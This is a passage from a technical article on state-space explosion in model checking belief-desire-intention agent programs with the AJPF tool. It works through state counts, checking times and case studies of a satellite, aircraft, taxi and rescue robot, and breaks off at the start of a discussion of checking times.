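# State-space explosion and the size limits of verifiable agent programs

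## Agent programs and how a model checker tests them

State-space explosion is the exponential growth in the number of situations a system can reach as it gains independent parts. It is the main practical obstacle to model checking, in which a tool automatically checks everything a system could do against a stated requirement. Since the early 2000s, a fairly small group of researchers has applied model checking to agent programs, which decide what an aircraft, a satellite or a robot should do next. Anyone who wants guarantees about autonomous machines needs to know how large such a program can get before the checking fails. The limit may come from the present tools, or it may be inherent in requiring a proof.

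### Beliefs, goals and plans

The programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Each one holds beliefs about itself and its surroundings, desires (which most programmers call goals), and intentions. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes intentions as the immediate goals that the agent is trying to achieve. A belief is a formula in a data structure, and the agent "believes" it if the software can find it there or derive it by rules. These mental terms don't imply that the agent has an inner life.

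Plans connect beliefs and goals to behaviour. A plan has a trigger (the event that calls it up), a guard (what the agent must believe, or have as a goal, for the plan to apply) and a body (the steps to take). Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, give a complete program for a simple unmanned aircraft. Its language is Gwendolen, the BDI language behind most of the checked programs, and it has only three plans:

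| Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| `+!fly` | none | `+airborne` |
| `+airborne` | none | `normal`, `+normalFlight`, `+direction(straight)` |
| `+collision` | believes `airborne` | `evade` |

A plus sign marks something new and an exclamation mark marks a goal, so `+!fly` means that the agent takes on the goal of flying. `+airborne` means that the agent gains the belief `airborne`. `normal` and `evade` are actions, which the program passes to conventional control code.

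An interpreter runs the program in a loop called the reasoning cycle. *Gwendolen* (Dennis and Farwer, 2008) divides this loop into six stages. The interpreter picks an intention, collects the plans whose trigger and guard match, selects one (by default the first in the list), carries out the next step of that plan's body, checks the environment for new information, and reads incoming messages.

The aircraft starts with the goal `fly` and no beliefs. This is a perform goal, which ends once the agent has gone through the steps, whereas an achieve goal, the other common kind, stays until the agent holds the matching belief. The goal triggers the first plan, which only adds the belief `airborne`. The new belief triggers the second plan, and the agent flies straight ahead until its radar detects another aircraft.

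That report is a percept, a discrete fact from the environment. Under the 2008 rules, it first creates an intention to add a belief. A later pass through the cycle adds `collision`, and the interpreter then considers the third plan. The agent evades if it believes it is airborne; otherwise no plan fits, and the interpreter discards the event. The agent would therefore not respond to a warning that became a belief before `airborne` did. Even a program with three plans can contain a mistake about the order of events, and such mistakes are easy to miss by reading the code.

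### Writing down a requirement

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is the tool that produced most of the results on Gwendolen programs. It takes requirements written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. □p ("always p") means that p holds in this state and every later one, and ◇p ("eventually p") means that p holds in this state or some later one. A program meets a requirement only if every run of the program meets it.

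AJPF adds operators that refer to the agents. Dennis (2024), in *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*, the current guide to the software, lists six:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B(a, f) | agent a believes f |
| G(a, f) | agent a has the goal f |
| I(a, f) | agent a has the goal f and has selected a plan for it |
| ID(a, f) | agent a intends to take the action f |
| A(a, f) | the last action to change the environment was f, by agent a |
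| P(f) | f holds in the environment as a percept, whether or not any agent has noticed |

The obvious requirement for the aircraft, with `ua` as the agent's name, is

□( B(ua, collision) → ◇A(ua, evade) )

The formula means that, at every point in a run, if the aircraft believes a collision is coming, it eventually evades. The two-stage paper explains its requirement in nearly these words but prints the formula without the opening □. Read strictly, the printed formula applies only to the first state of a run, where this agent has no beliefs, so it is trivially true.

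The choice between B and P also affects the result. The radar in this example works nine times out of ten. If P(collision) replaces B(ua, collision), the requirement no longer holds on every run, because the radar sometimes misses an aircraft that is there. Dennis and colleagues exported the program's state space to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculated a 0.9 probability that the aircraft evades. The version with B ignores the radar's reliability and tests only whether the agent acts properly on its beliefs. Nearly all verification of BDI agent programs is of this kind.

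The language also cannot express one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs, or a belief about the future. It has no operator for "in the next step", partly because it is often unclear what the next step of a BDI program is. It cannot express elapsed time either, so an aircraft that evades an hour late still satisfies the formula above.

### What happens during a run

AJPF is an extension of Java PathFinder (JPF), a NASA tool for checking Java programs. It starts with the requirement's formula and lists the elementary propositions it must track, here B(ua, collision) and A(ua, evade). It also negates the formula and translates the negation into a finite automaton, called the property automaton. For the aircraft, the negation describes a run on which the agent at some point believes a collision is coming and from then on never evades. The automaton accepts exactly these runs, and the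 rest of AJPF's job is to search for one.

JPF then starts the interpreter, with the agent program loaded and a Java class acting as the environment. An ordinary Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java code, runs a program once from start to finish. JPF has its own virtual machine, which can save the program's state and return to it. When the run reaches a choice, such as which agent moves next or how a random event turns out, JPF saves the state, follows one option to its end, then returns and follows the next.

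To handle random events for the aircraft, Dennis and colleagues wrote a Java class that holds a short list of options with their probabilities. In normal operation, the class draws one of them. Under JPF, other code intercepts the draw and returns every option in turn. Branching on the random number itself was infeasible, since a double-precision number would have given 2⁶⁴ branches.

At the end of each reasoning cycle, or after each rule if the interpreter's designer prefers, the software checks the agent's data and marks each proposition as true or false. A second component, outside JPF's virtual machine, records each state's number, these labels, and the transitions between states. The result is a graph that represents each complete Java program state, with all its objects and threads, as a number and a few labels.

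The aircraft's whole graph has 16 states, and the published fragment tracks two propositions, P(collision) and A(ua, evade). Both are false in state 3, which leads to state 4 with probability 0.9 and to state 11 with probability 0.1. In both of these states another aircraft is on a collision course, but the radar reports it only on the branch through state 4. That branch continues through state 5 to state 6, where A(ua, evade) is true.

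JPF also compares every state it reaches with the ones it has stored, and turns back when it finds a match. In a sample run in the manual, the program has two agents, a lifter and a medic, and the requirement is □¬B(medic, bad), meaning that the medic never believes `bad`. JPF reached 2,055 new states, arrived at stored states 210 times, and backtracked 2,265 times, which is the sum of the two. The result was "no errors detected".

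The checker reaches that verdict by running the property automaton against the graph. It pairs program states with automaton states and looks for a path that the automaton accepts. Since the graph is finite, a run that goes on forever must eventually go round a loop, so the checker searches for a loop that the program can reach and the automaton accepts. If there is one, the path to it is a counterexample that the programmer can replay. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, 2008) presented the first version, in which the automaton ran inside JPF's virtual machine beside the agent program. Later versions moved the automaton to the ordinary virtual machine, which is faster.

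Two early failures show how literal the search is. Dennis and Farwer had an agent pick up a block and checked that it never believes both that it has the block and that its hands are empty. The requirement failed because a sloppy plan adds the first belief before it removes the second. In another program, one agent asks a second to pick something up, and the first should eventually believe that the job is done. This also failed, because JPF did not assume that every agent gets a turn and so found a run in which the second agent never does anything. A programmer might reasonably dismiss this second counterexample, but only after deciding that the real scheduler is fair.

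AJPF is an explicit-state checker. As described above, it runs the program on concrete values and stores the states one at a time. This matters for size because the checker has to visit two situations separately even if they differ in only one belief. The two-stage paper and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) both describe JPF as explicit-state, but the two-stage paper also writes that such tools use "symbolic execution". That term usually means running a program on symbols that stand for many input values at once, which AJPF does not do in the procedure above.

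### Why check the program itself

Some other ways of checking a program take less effort. Testing runs the program on selected cases, which is fast but cannot rule out a fault in the untested cases. Theorem proving shows by logical deduction that the program meets its requirement. The result is conclusive, but an expert usually has to guide the proof. Conventional model checking exhaustively and automatically checks a model of the system that somebody wrote in the checker's own language. Program model checking is also exhaustive and automatic, but it executes the program's actual code along every path, so there is no separate model of the agent that could be wrong.

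For Dennis and colleagues, the last point matters mainly for certification. An aviation authority approving an autonomous aircraft will give more weight to evidence about the software that will fly than to evidence about an idealised version of it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the same reason for choosing a BDI agent to make a system's executive decisions, and adds that the check happens off-line, so it adds no overhead to the running agent.

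The argument is sound within limits, but "the deployed code" covers less than it seems to. The verification result applies to the deployed agent only if that agent runs on the interpreter that AJPF used. Many BDI languages have a standard interpreter that is quicker and more convenient, and Dennis and colleagues compare choosing between the two to choosing between C compilers. However, two interpreters for the same language may not behave alike. When the group built its own interpreter for GOAL, another BDI language, it did not prove that the interpreter matched the language's published definition, although it thought such a proof feasible. The environment is also still a model. Somebody has to write a Java class that specifies which percepts can arrive and when, and the checker will never visit a situation that the class leaves out.

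### From SPIN to AJPF

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) began this line of work by translating programs in AgentSpeak(F), a variant of the BDI language AgentSpeak, into Promela, the input language of the SPIN model checker, which originated at Bell Laboratories in the 1980s. Their case study was a simulated auction. The approach worked, but each of the many other BDI languages would have needed its own hand-made encoding of beliefs, goals and plans.

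The universities of Durham and Liverpool planned a joint project to solve this, starting in September 2006 and running for 30 months. According to the project's page, MCAPL's *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages*, a common layer of Java code would capture what BDI languages share, and an extended JPF would check whatever ran on it. The layer became the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a toolkit for building interpreters, and the extended JPF became AJPF. Gwendolen was a by-product, a test language for the toolkit. The first results appeared in 2008, and Dennis and colleagues published the full account in 2011. It presents the system as the first comprehensive approach to verifying BDI programs and acknowledges in the abstract that it is "relatively slow".

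The framework is still in use. The manual of July 2024 lists research grants for robotics in nuclear and space settings among the framework's funding sources, and *Specifying Agent Ethics* takes its examples of machine ethics from work that used the framework. It is also dated, as the bundled version of JPF runs only on Java 8. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which surveys the field in support of a rival method, credits AJPF with checking the executions of agent programs, which the older AgentSpeak work did not do, but criticises it as particularly slow.

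## Where the states come from

The number of reachable states grows exponentially with the number of independent parts in a program. Each part multiplies the number of states, even if it takes only a few lines of code to add. A part with two possible conditions doubles it, so twenty such parts allow about a million combinations and thirty allow about a billion.

A state here is one complete configuration of the agents and their environment. In the 2011 account of AJPF, Dennis and colleagues list the parts of a single agent's configuration, including its beliefs, its current intention, its other intentions, the plans that currently apply, the messages it has received and sent, and the stage of its reasoning cycle. They also list the plan library and inference rules, which normally stay the same during a run. Two configurations that differ only in one unfinished step of an intention are therefore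 different states.

### Agents taking turns

If each of k agents has n possible configurations, the group has up to nᵏ joint configurations. With ten configurations each, two agents allow 100 joint configurations and six allow a million. An environment with e configurations multiplies the upper limit by e.

This is an upper bound, which agents come closest to when they act independently. Agents that wait for each other stay well below it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes two rescue robots, one that searches for a trapped person and one that lifts the rubble. The lifter does nothing until the searcher's message arrives, so the combined system has no states in which the lifter is working while the searcher is still looking.

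The checker also has to consider the order in which agents act. If two agents take l steps each, there are (2l)!/(l! × l!) possible orders. For ten steps each, that is 184,756. A third agent with ten steps raises the number to more than five trillion.

AJPF does not have to follow all these orders to the end, because JPF backtracks when it reaches a state it has already stored. Suppose neither agent's steps affect the other. The joint configuration then depends only on how many steps each agent has taken, from 0 to 10, so the 184,756 orders pass through only 11 × 11 = 121 states. Three such agents have 11³ = 1,331 states. State matching therefore avoids most of the work of exploring different orders, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

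Two histories merge only if they produce exactly the same data. An agent that acquires the same five beliefs in different orders could store them as any of 120 different lists. Dennis and colleagues point out in the two-stage paper that an interpreter therefore has to keep every set in a canonical form, so that JPF treats equal sets as equal. Records of the past can also prevent merging. An agent that keeps every message it has sent carries part of its history in its state, and a belief that counted the agent's steps would make every state new.

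The same problem arises inside a single agent, which can be partway through several intentions at once. If it has *a* intentions of *s* steps each, there are up to (*s* + 1)ᵃ possible combinations of progress. By default the framework picks the first intention in a queue, so the checker does not branch on that choice. But percepts and messages can start new intentions at different moments, which still produces many of these combinations. A programmer can prevent some of them with a lock, which keeps one intention current until the agent releases it. The cruise-control agent in the 2018 study locks the steps that order a lane change.

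### Every combination of percepts

For a single agent, the environment is usually the bigger problem. If m independent percepts can each be present or absent, there are 2ᵐ combinations, and the checker has to try all of them each time the environment draws a new set. Over t draws there are up to 2ᵐᵗ input histories, although state matching again merges some of them. Dennis and colleagues say that sensor inputs limit their method, and they consider the number of values a more serious problem than the number of sensors.

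The main example is an agent that moves a satellite to its place in a formation in low Earth orbit and switches fuel lines when one ruptures. To verify the agent, the researchers replaced everything outside it with a Java class. Each time the agent acts, the class draws a new random set of percepts, and the checker tries every possible set. The percepts stay the same between actions because the researchers assumed that reasoning takes no time. This assumption already limited the number of states, since an environment that could change during reasoning would add more branches.

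The satellite's possible percepts can be read from the code that turns sensor data into beliefs. Each of the three thrusters may be broken. There are eight position names (one of which is `none`), and for each name the satellite may be close to that position and may have received a plan for getting there. This makes 3 + 8 + 8 = 19 yes/no inputs, and 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations after every action. A satellite in a team can also receive twelve different messages about formations and positions, which brings the total to 31 inputs and more than two billion combinations.

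The experiments allowed far fewer:

| Experiment | Inputs allowed | Combinations per action |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | close to `middle`; plan for `middle` | 2² = 4 |
| One satellite, thruster x can fail | the same two; x broken | 2³ = 8 |
| One satellite, any thruster can fail | the same two; x, y and z broken | 2⁵ = 32 |
| Follower in a team | the same two; orders to form a line and to drop it | 2⁴ = 16 |
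| Leader of a team | one "in position" message from each of four followers | 2⁴ = 16 |
| One satellite, all inputs | all 19 | 2¹⁹ = 524,288 |

These counts leave out the percepts that report which fuel line a thruster is using. Both experiments with thruster faults included some of these percepts, so their true counts are higher.

The counts also treat the inputs as independent, but a satellite cannot be close to `left` and `right` at the same time. If it could be close to at most one position and receive at most one plan at a time, the 19 inputs would have only 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 combinations. Much of the explosion therefore comes from situations that should never occur. Removing them is risky, though, because a faulty sensor can report contradictory readings.

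Some unlikely sequences of events also mattered. Model checking revealed gaps in the satellite program's plans after the program had been through simulation and tests on physical hardware. In one sequence, a thruster reported a fault again after the agent had fixed it, and in another, the agent learned of a broken thruster after it had aborted its manoeuvre. The programmers added plans for both.

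### The requirement adds states too

The checker explores pairs of program states and automaton states, so a program with N states and a property automaton with q states can produce up to N × q pairs. In the worst case, q grows exponentially with the length of the requirement.

The number of states grows because the automaton has to keep track of which requests are still outstanding. For example, the assumption □(request → ◇reply) means that every request eventually gets a reply. An automaton for this assumption needs two states, one for when a request is outstanding and one for when none is. Each further assumption of this kind, about a different request and reply, doubles the number of states, so r assumptions need at least 2ʳ states.

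The satellite requirements contain many assumptions like this. In one of them, the agent must eventually believe that it is holding its position, provided that four things are true:

- Whenever it asks for a plan, it eventually gets one.
- Whenever it carries out a plan, it eventually believes it has arrived.
- Switching the fuel line of thruster x eventually repairs the thruster.
- A fault in x never forces the agent to abort.

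The last two assumptions concern only thruster x. Adding them for y and z would bring the total to eight. Each assumption has two states, so there would be up to 2⁸ = 256 combinations instead of 2⁴ = 16. Dennis and colleagues could not build the larger automaton in a reasonable time, so they checked this requirement only for faults in x.

An automaton with a few hundred states is small for model checking, so the failure probably stems as much from AJPF's construction method as from the requirement. In the two-stage paper, Dennis and colleagues describe AJPF's temporal-logic algorithm as a direct adaptation of published ones and acknowledge that it is not highly optimised.

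### What a tool counts as one state

Published state counts depend heavily on the tool, which makes them an unreliable way to compare verified programs. In AJPF, they depend first on whether the interpreter's designer chose to check the agent's data after every rule or once per reasoning cycle. Since one cycle applies several rules, the same program can appear to take several times as many steps under an interpreter that checks after every rule as under one that checks once per cycle.

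With partial-order reduction, which skips orderings that cannot affect the result, JPF typically registers a new transition only where the run can branch, so a long calculation without choices can count as a single transition. In a model written by hand for a different checker, the author decides what counts as a step.

Some state counts cover the program alone, while others count pairs of program and automaton states. The satellite figures count pairs, which is why the team's leader, with identical inputs, had 1,381 states under one requirement and 1,563 under another. Dividing the number of pairs by the size of the automaton doesn't give the number of program states, because many pairs are unreachable and AJPF can skip program states that are irrelevant to the requirement. Counts from different tools therefore show very little about which program is larger. Comparisons within one tool are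 safer, as long as the interpreter and the requirement stay the same.

### Program length, behaviours and states

The length of a program is no better a guide to the number of states. The searching robot's code, including its plans, is the same for an area of any size. If the robot could check squares in any order, it might believe any of 2⁹ = 512 sets of squares to be empty on a 3 × 3 grid, and any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 on a 4 × 4 grid.

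Another measure is the number of behaviours, meaning the different sequences of successful and failed actions that a program can produce. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated this number to find out whether anyone could test a BDI program thoroughly. They treated the program as a goal-plan tree in which any action can fail. Each goal has j plans, and the agent needs only one to succeed. Each plan has k sub-goals, all of which must succeed, with actions before, between and after them.

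Without failure handling, a goal fails as soon as the chosen plan does. With it, the agent tries the remaining plans, as many BDI platforms do. Suppose that one plan has s successful and f failed behaviours. For a goal with i untried plans, the number of successful behaviours is then

succ(i) = i × [s + f × succ(i − 1)], with succ(0) = 0.

The agent picks one of the i plans. Either that plan succeeds, in one of s ways, or it fails in one of f ways and the goal succeeds with the plans that are left. For the goal to fail, every plan has to fail:

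fail(i) = i × f × fail(i − 1), with fail(0) = 1.

The next step up the tree is a plan with k sub-goals. If each sub-goal has S successful and F failed behaviours, and there is one action in each gap, then

s = Sᵏ and f = 1 + (F + S) × (1 + S + … + Sᵏ⁻¹).

The 1 stands for a failure of the first action. The rest counts the cases in which some sub-goal, or the action after it, fails once everything before it has succeeded. With two plans per goal and two sub-goals per plan, the numbers grow as follows:

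| Part of the tree | Successful behaviours | Failed behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with one action | 1 | 1 |
| Goal with two such plans | 4 | 2 |
| Plan with two such goals | 16 | 31 |
| Goal with two such plans | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Plan with two such goals | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| Top-level goal | 6,332,669,231,104 | about 1.8 × 10¹³ |

The tree contains 62 actions, and a run without failures uses 13 of them. If the agent never tried a second plan, it would have 128 successful behaviours. By comparison, a procedural program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about seven billion paths.

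Winikoff and Cranefield checked their model against JACK, an industrial BDI platform, which produced the predicted 6 and 162 behaviours for two small trees. Real programs are less regular than these trees, so the researchers also analysed a workflow application from Daimler with 57 goals. It had 294,912 successful behaviours without failure handling and between about 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ with it, depending on how many actions each plan contains. They concluded that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible.

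That conclusion assumes that a set of tests must cover every path. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, repeated the analysis with a weaker standard, which requires the tests to take every branch at least once. Under this standard, the 62-action tree needs 141 tests instead of more than 10¹³, and failure handling, which caused most of the growth in the first analysis, makes little difference. Winikoff considers this standard a bare minimum because an agent's response can depend on what it did earlier, so a branch that works on one path may fail on another.

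A model checker explores each state once, with every transition out of it, so it covers all the paths without listing them and does not have to choose between these standards. Suppose the agent's configuration records only which action comes next and which plans have already failed for the goals still open. Each goal then has four times as many states as one of its plans, because either of its two plans can be tried first or second. Each plan with sub-goals has three states for its own actions, plus the states of its two sub-goals. A goal therefore has 4, 44 or 364 states, depending on its level, counting from the bottom of the tree. With one final state for success and one for failure, the program has 366 states, although it has more than twenty trillion behaviours.

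Most useful agents retain more of their history than this. Their actions change their beliefs and surroundings, and each lasting change can keep two paths from reaching the same state. If the agent stored the result of every action it tried, in order, no two histories would lead to the same state, and the checker would have to follow all twenty trillion behaviours separately.

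## How large the verified programs were and how long checking took

The programs in the table below are small. AJPF explored between 16 and 25,465 states for them, and the timed runs took between one second and 79 minutes. Some checks take longer. In the 2011 account, Dennis and colleagues needed nine hours to check a program with two rubbish-collecting robots, and the two-stage paper mentions checks that take days in extreme cases.

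| Program | Agents | Plans | Inputs allowed | States | Time | Machine | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract net, one task | 3 | – | – | 79 to 294 | – | – | 2011 |
| Satellite, no faults | 1 | 21+ | 2 percepts | 33 | 10 s | 2.8 GHz MacBook, 8 GB | c. 2013 |
| Satellite, thruster x can fail | 1 | 21+ | 4 percepts | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s | same | c. 2013 |
| Satellite, any thruster can fail | 1 | 21+ | 8 percepts | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s | same | c. 2013 |
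| Satellite as a follower | 1 | 21+ | 2 percepts, 2 messages | 472 | 3 min 15 s and 3 min 34 s | same | c. 2013 |
| Leader, line: formation completed | 1 | – | 4 messages | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s | same | c. 2013 |
| Leader, line: no double assignments | 1 | – | 4 messages | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s | same | c. 2013 |
| Leader, two formations: square completed | 1 | – | 4 messages | 1,892 | 29 min 58 s | same | c. 2013 |
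| Leader, two formations: line follows square | 1 | – | 4 messages | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s | same | c. 2013 |
| Simple aircraft | 1 | 3 | collision warning | 16 | 1 s | 2.6 GHz laptop, 16 GB | 2015 |
| Aircraft and air traffic control | 2 | 22 | collision warning, arrival | 42 | 3 s | same | 2015 |
| The same pair, largest extension | 2 | – | further inputs at the start | 408 | 19 s | same | 2015 |
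| Taxi facing a collision | 1 | – | damage levels of 3 obstacles | 25,465 | – | 2.7 GHz MacBook Pro, 8 GB | 2017 |

The plan counts come from the published code. The satellite listing leaves out some initialisation and clean-up code, so 21 is a minimum. The percept counts include reports of which fuel line a thruster is using.

These figures are old. The satellite study is dated 2018, but its laptop ran a 2012 version of Mac OS X, and its reference list has several 2013 papers marked as forthcoming. A current computer would finish the same runs sooner, but it would not greatly increase the size of program that can be checked. If every yes/no input doubles the number of states, a machine ten times as fast can handle about three more inputs in the same time.

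### Contract nets and auctions

The earliest programs in the table follow the contract net protocol, a standard way for agents to share out work. A manager announces a task, other agents offer to do it, and the manager accepts the first offer it receives. Dennis and colleagues proved that the manager eventually believes all its goals have been achieved. They tried the program with one task and with two. They mention up to six agents when describing the scenario, but five or fewer in their conclusion.

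They also checked an auction, in which several agents send bids to an auctioneer and the highest bid wins. The requirement was that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won. More elaborate versions let agents combine their bids. If three agents can pay 100, 150 and 200, the third always wins unless the first two form a coalition and bid 250. In one version, an agent looks for a partner only after losing a round. In another, an agent approaches only agents it trusts, and stops trusting a partner if their joint bid loses.

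In both scenarios, the number of states grew exponentially as the researchers added agents. They called the number of agents a crude measure of complexity, which is fair because the auction agents also differ in how much they have to decide. Still, exponential growth is expected, since each added agent multiplies the number of possible joint configurations, and it appeared with only a handful of agents.

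The contract net also gives a clean measurement of how much the requirement matters. The researchers took one version of the program, with three agents and one task, and checked six requirements against it:

| Requirement | States |
|---|---|
| Eventually one of two bidders has the goal of doing the task | 79 |
| Eventually one of them has also selected a plan for it | 79 |
| Eventually the task is done in the environment | 106 |
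| Eventually the manager believes the task is done | 152 |
| Whenever a given bidder has the goal, it eventually acts on it | 281 |
| Whenever a bidder has the goal of responding, it eventually acts or the other bidder believes it has won the task | 294 |

The program is the same in every row, but the largest count is nearly four times the smallest. One reason is probably that AJPF can abandon a path as soon as an "eventually" requirement comes true on it. A bidder takes on its goal early in the run, but the manager learns the result only at the end. The last two requirements begin with "whenever", so the checker has to follow each path to its end in case the condition arises again.

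AJPF worked on these programs, in which several agents exchanged messages. None of the programs had to handle a physical environment, so they give little evidence of whether AJPF would work for a machine with unreliable sensors.

### The satellite and its leader

The satellite program is better evidence because its developers wrote it for a project on agent-controlled satellites, without verification in mind, and checked it only afterwards. The satellite has three thrusters, each with two fuel lines. The agent asks a conventional control program for a manoeuvre plan, executes it, and then holds its position. If a thruster breaks while using its first fuel line, the agent switches to the second. If the second also fails, the agent aborts and informs its leader.

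Dennis and colleagues proved two requirements for the case without faults, each with 33 states in 10 seconds. The first is that the agent eventually believes it is holding its position, assuming that a requested manoeuvre plan always arrives and that executing it always brings the satellite to the middle of the line. The second doesn't assume that the plan arrives, and requires that the agent either eventually believes it is in position or never believes it has a plan for getting there.

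Allowing faults in all three thrusters raised the count to 16,609 states, about 500 times as many, and the checking time rose almost as steeply. The code was the same, but the researchers had allowed six more percepts and changed the requirement, so the percepts may not account for the whole increase.

The longest run in the table proved one of the weaker statements, that if a manoeuvre plan arrives, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. An agent that noticed the fault and then did nothing would satisfy this statement. The run with 2,890 states proved a more useful one, that under the four assumptions listed in the previous section, the agent recovers from faults in thruster x and holds its position.

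The leader agent has no sensors. It assigns four satellites to positions, tells them which formation to adopt, and waits for each to report that it is in place. The researchers proved that the leader eventually believes the line is complete if every satellite it has informed eventually reports back. They then gave it a second task, in which the satellites form a square and then a line, and proved that the leader eventually believes the square is complete and later believes the line is complete.

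The text describes two further requirements, that the leader never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions and never believes it has assigned two satellites to one position. The printed formula for the first is weaker than its description. It rules out a belief that satellite 1 is on the left, in the middle and on the right at once, but it allows a belief that satellite 1 is both on the left and in the middle. This may be a misprint, since the formula for the second requirement has the correct connective. If it is not, the checker's positive result covers less than the described requirement.

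When the satellite acts as a follower, it runs the same code but can also receive orders. The researchers proved that it reports being in position only if it believes that it is. They also proved that it eventually sends this report, provided that its manoeuvre plans arrive and work. For efficiency, they left thruster faults out of all the team experiments, so the experiments cover faults only in a satellite working alone.

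### Faults that the tests had missed

The published code shows how the programmers fixed the two gaps that model checking had found in the satellite program. When a repaired thruster reports a fault again, the agent now deletes its belief that the thruster is fixed and aborts. When news of a broken thruster arrives after an abort, the agent deletes the belief that the thruster is broken and does nothing further.

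In the earlier tests, the simulation included a "gremlin" agent that could insert hardware failures at specified points, and in the physical tests people pushed the satellites off course by hand. But a tester had to choose when the gremlin inserted each failure. Dennis and colleagues describe the missed cases as ones in which information changes particularly quickly, and a tester is unlikely to think of a repair followed at once by a second fault report. The checker did not need anyone to think of that sequence, because it tried every allowed combination of percepts after every action.

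Both sequences need only one faulty thruster, so they would fit within the experiment on thruster x, which had 2,890 states and took just over seven minutes. This is the best argument in these studies for checking small models, because it shows that a search can leave out most of a program's possible inputs and still find real mistakes, as long as it is exhaustive over the inputs it keeps.

### The aircraft and air traffic control

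In the two-stage paper, Dennis and colleagues moved from the simple aircraft to a longer mission with two agents, an aircraft and air traffic control. The aircraft starts on the ramp and asks for permission to taxi, to line up on the runway and to take off, in that order. Air traffic control may refuse the first request, and the aircraft then repeats it. In flight, the aircraft evades when its infrared sensor reports a collision course, and it lands when the navigation system reports arrival. The aircraft has 17 plans and air traffic control has 5.

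These 22 plans produce only 42 states. Most of the mission is a fixed sequence in which each agent waits for the other, so very little can happen in a different order. The satellite program has about as many plans but reached 16,609 states, because more things can happen to it while it runs.

The researchers then made three extended versions by adding interactions with the environment at the start of the run. The number of states rose from 42 to 98, 200 and 408, roughly doubling each time. Generating the state space took 3 seconds for the original version and 6, 10 and 19 seconds for the extended ones. When AJPF checked a requirement directly and could skip irrelevant states, it needed 13 seconds and 343 states for the largest version.

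The requirement for the two-agent program was that every collision course leads to an evasive manoeuvre. As with the simple aircraft, PRISM calculated that this held with probability 0.9, which is the sensor's reliability. The researchers treated the result mainly as a sign that the exported state space was accurate.

The result is less informative about the agent. In the printed code, both collision plans add a belief called `EmergencyAvoid`, but the plan that returns the aircraft to its old course tests for `emergencyAvoid`. This may be a printing error, but if the real program has the same mismatch, the aircraft never resumes its course after evading. Neither collision plan would then apply to a second warning, since both require a belief that the first evasion removed. The figure of 0.9 does not rule this out, because it could also result from an environment that produces only one collision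 course per run. Whether or not the program has this fault, a positive result for one requirement leaves a program's other behaviour unchecked, even when the program has only 42 states.

### Road vehicles

In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) checked a Gwendolen program that controls a self-driving taxi. The taxi moves on a square grid, collects passengers, and learns where the obstacles are as it goes. The program has four groups of plans and nine actions. If the taxi cannot avoid a collision, it should hit the obstacle that would damage it least.

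The published result concerns this last choice. The taxi has one ride to complete. Obstacles occupy three of the four squares next to it, and the environment treats the fourth as temporarily blocked. Each obstacle can cause low, moderate or high damage, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations. The researchers proved that the taxi chooses an obstacle with the lowest damage level present. AJPF explored 25,465 states, and its longest path was 444 steps.

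That is the largest state count in the table, and it covers one ride with one arrangement of obstacles. Fernandes and colleagues call it a count of "environment states", whereas the satellite figures are counts of pairs of program and automaton states, so the taxi's search was not necessarily larger than the satellite's. The requirement also has several "eventually" clauses, which tend to increase the count. Fernandes and colleagues write that they verified all of the agent's plans but chose to present this case because a wrong choice here could do the most harm.

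The cruise-control agent in the satellite study shows that an agent with few inputs does not need such severe restrictions. Its single-lane version has seven plans and four inputs: whether the distance to the car ahead is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating, and whether the driver is braking. Dennis and colleagues allowed every combination, even simultaneous accelerating and braking, and proved that the agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe. A second version, which can change lanes, has seven inputs, or 128 combinations. They proved that this agent moves left or right only if it believes the move is safe. They reported no state counts or times for either version.

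### A robot that rescues people

Some verified decision programs were small because the researchers had to build a small environment for them. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) builds on an experiment in which a robot tries to stop people, played by small robots, from walking into a hole. The robot's "consequence engine" simulates each available action and removes those with worse outcomes for the humans. With two people in danger, the original robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

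Those tests took place in a physical arena, which has no finite set of positions. For AJPF, the researchers rebuilt the scenario on a 5 × 5 grid with the hole in the centre. At each step, the robot may move to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot and two people can be arranged on the 25 squares in at most 25³ = 15,625 ways, and far fewer of these can occur because the people only move towards the hole.

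AJPF confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. The researchers could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because it sometimes lies between the robot and the person. They did prove that a person does not fall in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

Dennis and colleagues had not expected this to hold for both people, since the robot should sometimes have to choose between them. That choice never arose in the model because the robot always moved first to the same far corner, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second person whenever both were in danger. They point out that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among the equally good squares. Random choice would have added branches to the search, so the fixed first move made the model smaller but left out the hardest decision.

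Other applications are still at the design stage. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* describes a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store, measures radiation near the drums and keeps its distance from them. The paper proposes using AJPF to check the rover's agent, for example to show that it eventually believes it has reached its destination. It leaves building the system to future work, so it reports no program size or checking time.

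### Why time does not follow the number of states

If every state took equally long, the state count alone would predict the running time. For the aircraft pair, it nearly does. The times fit a fixed start-up cost of about one second plus 0.04 seconds per state. The satellite study has a much wider spread:

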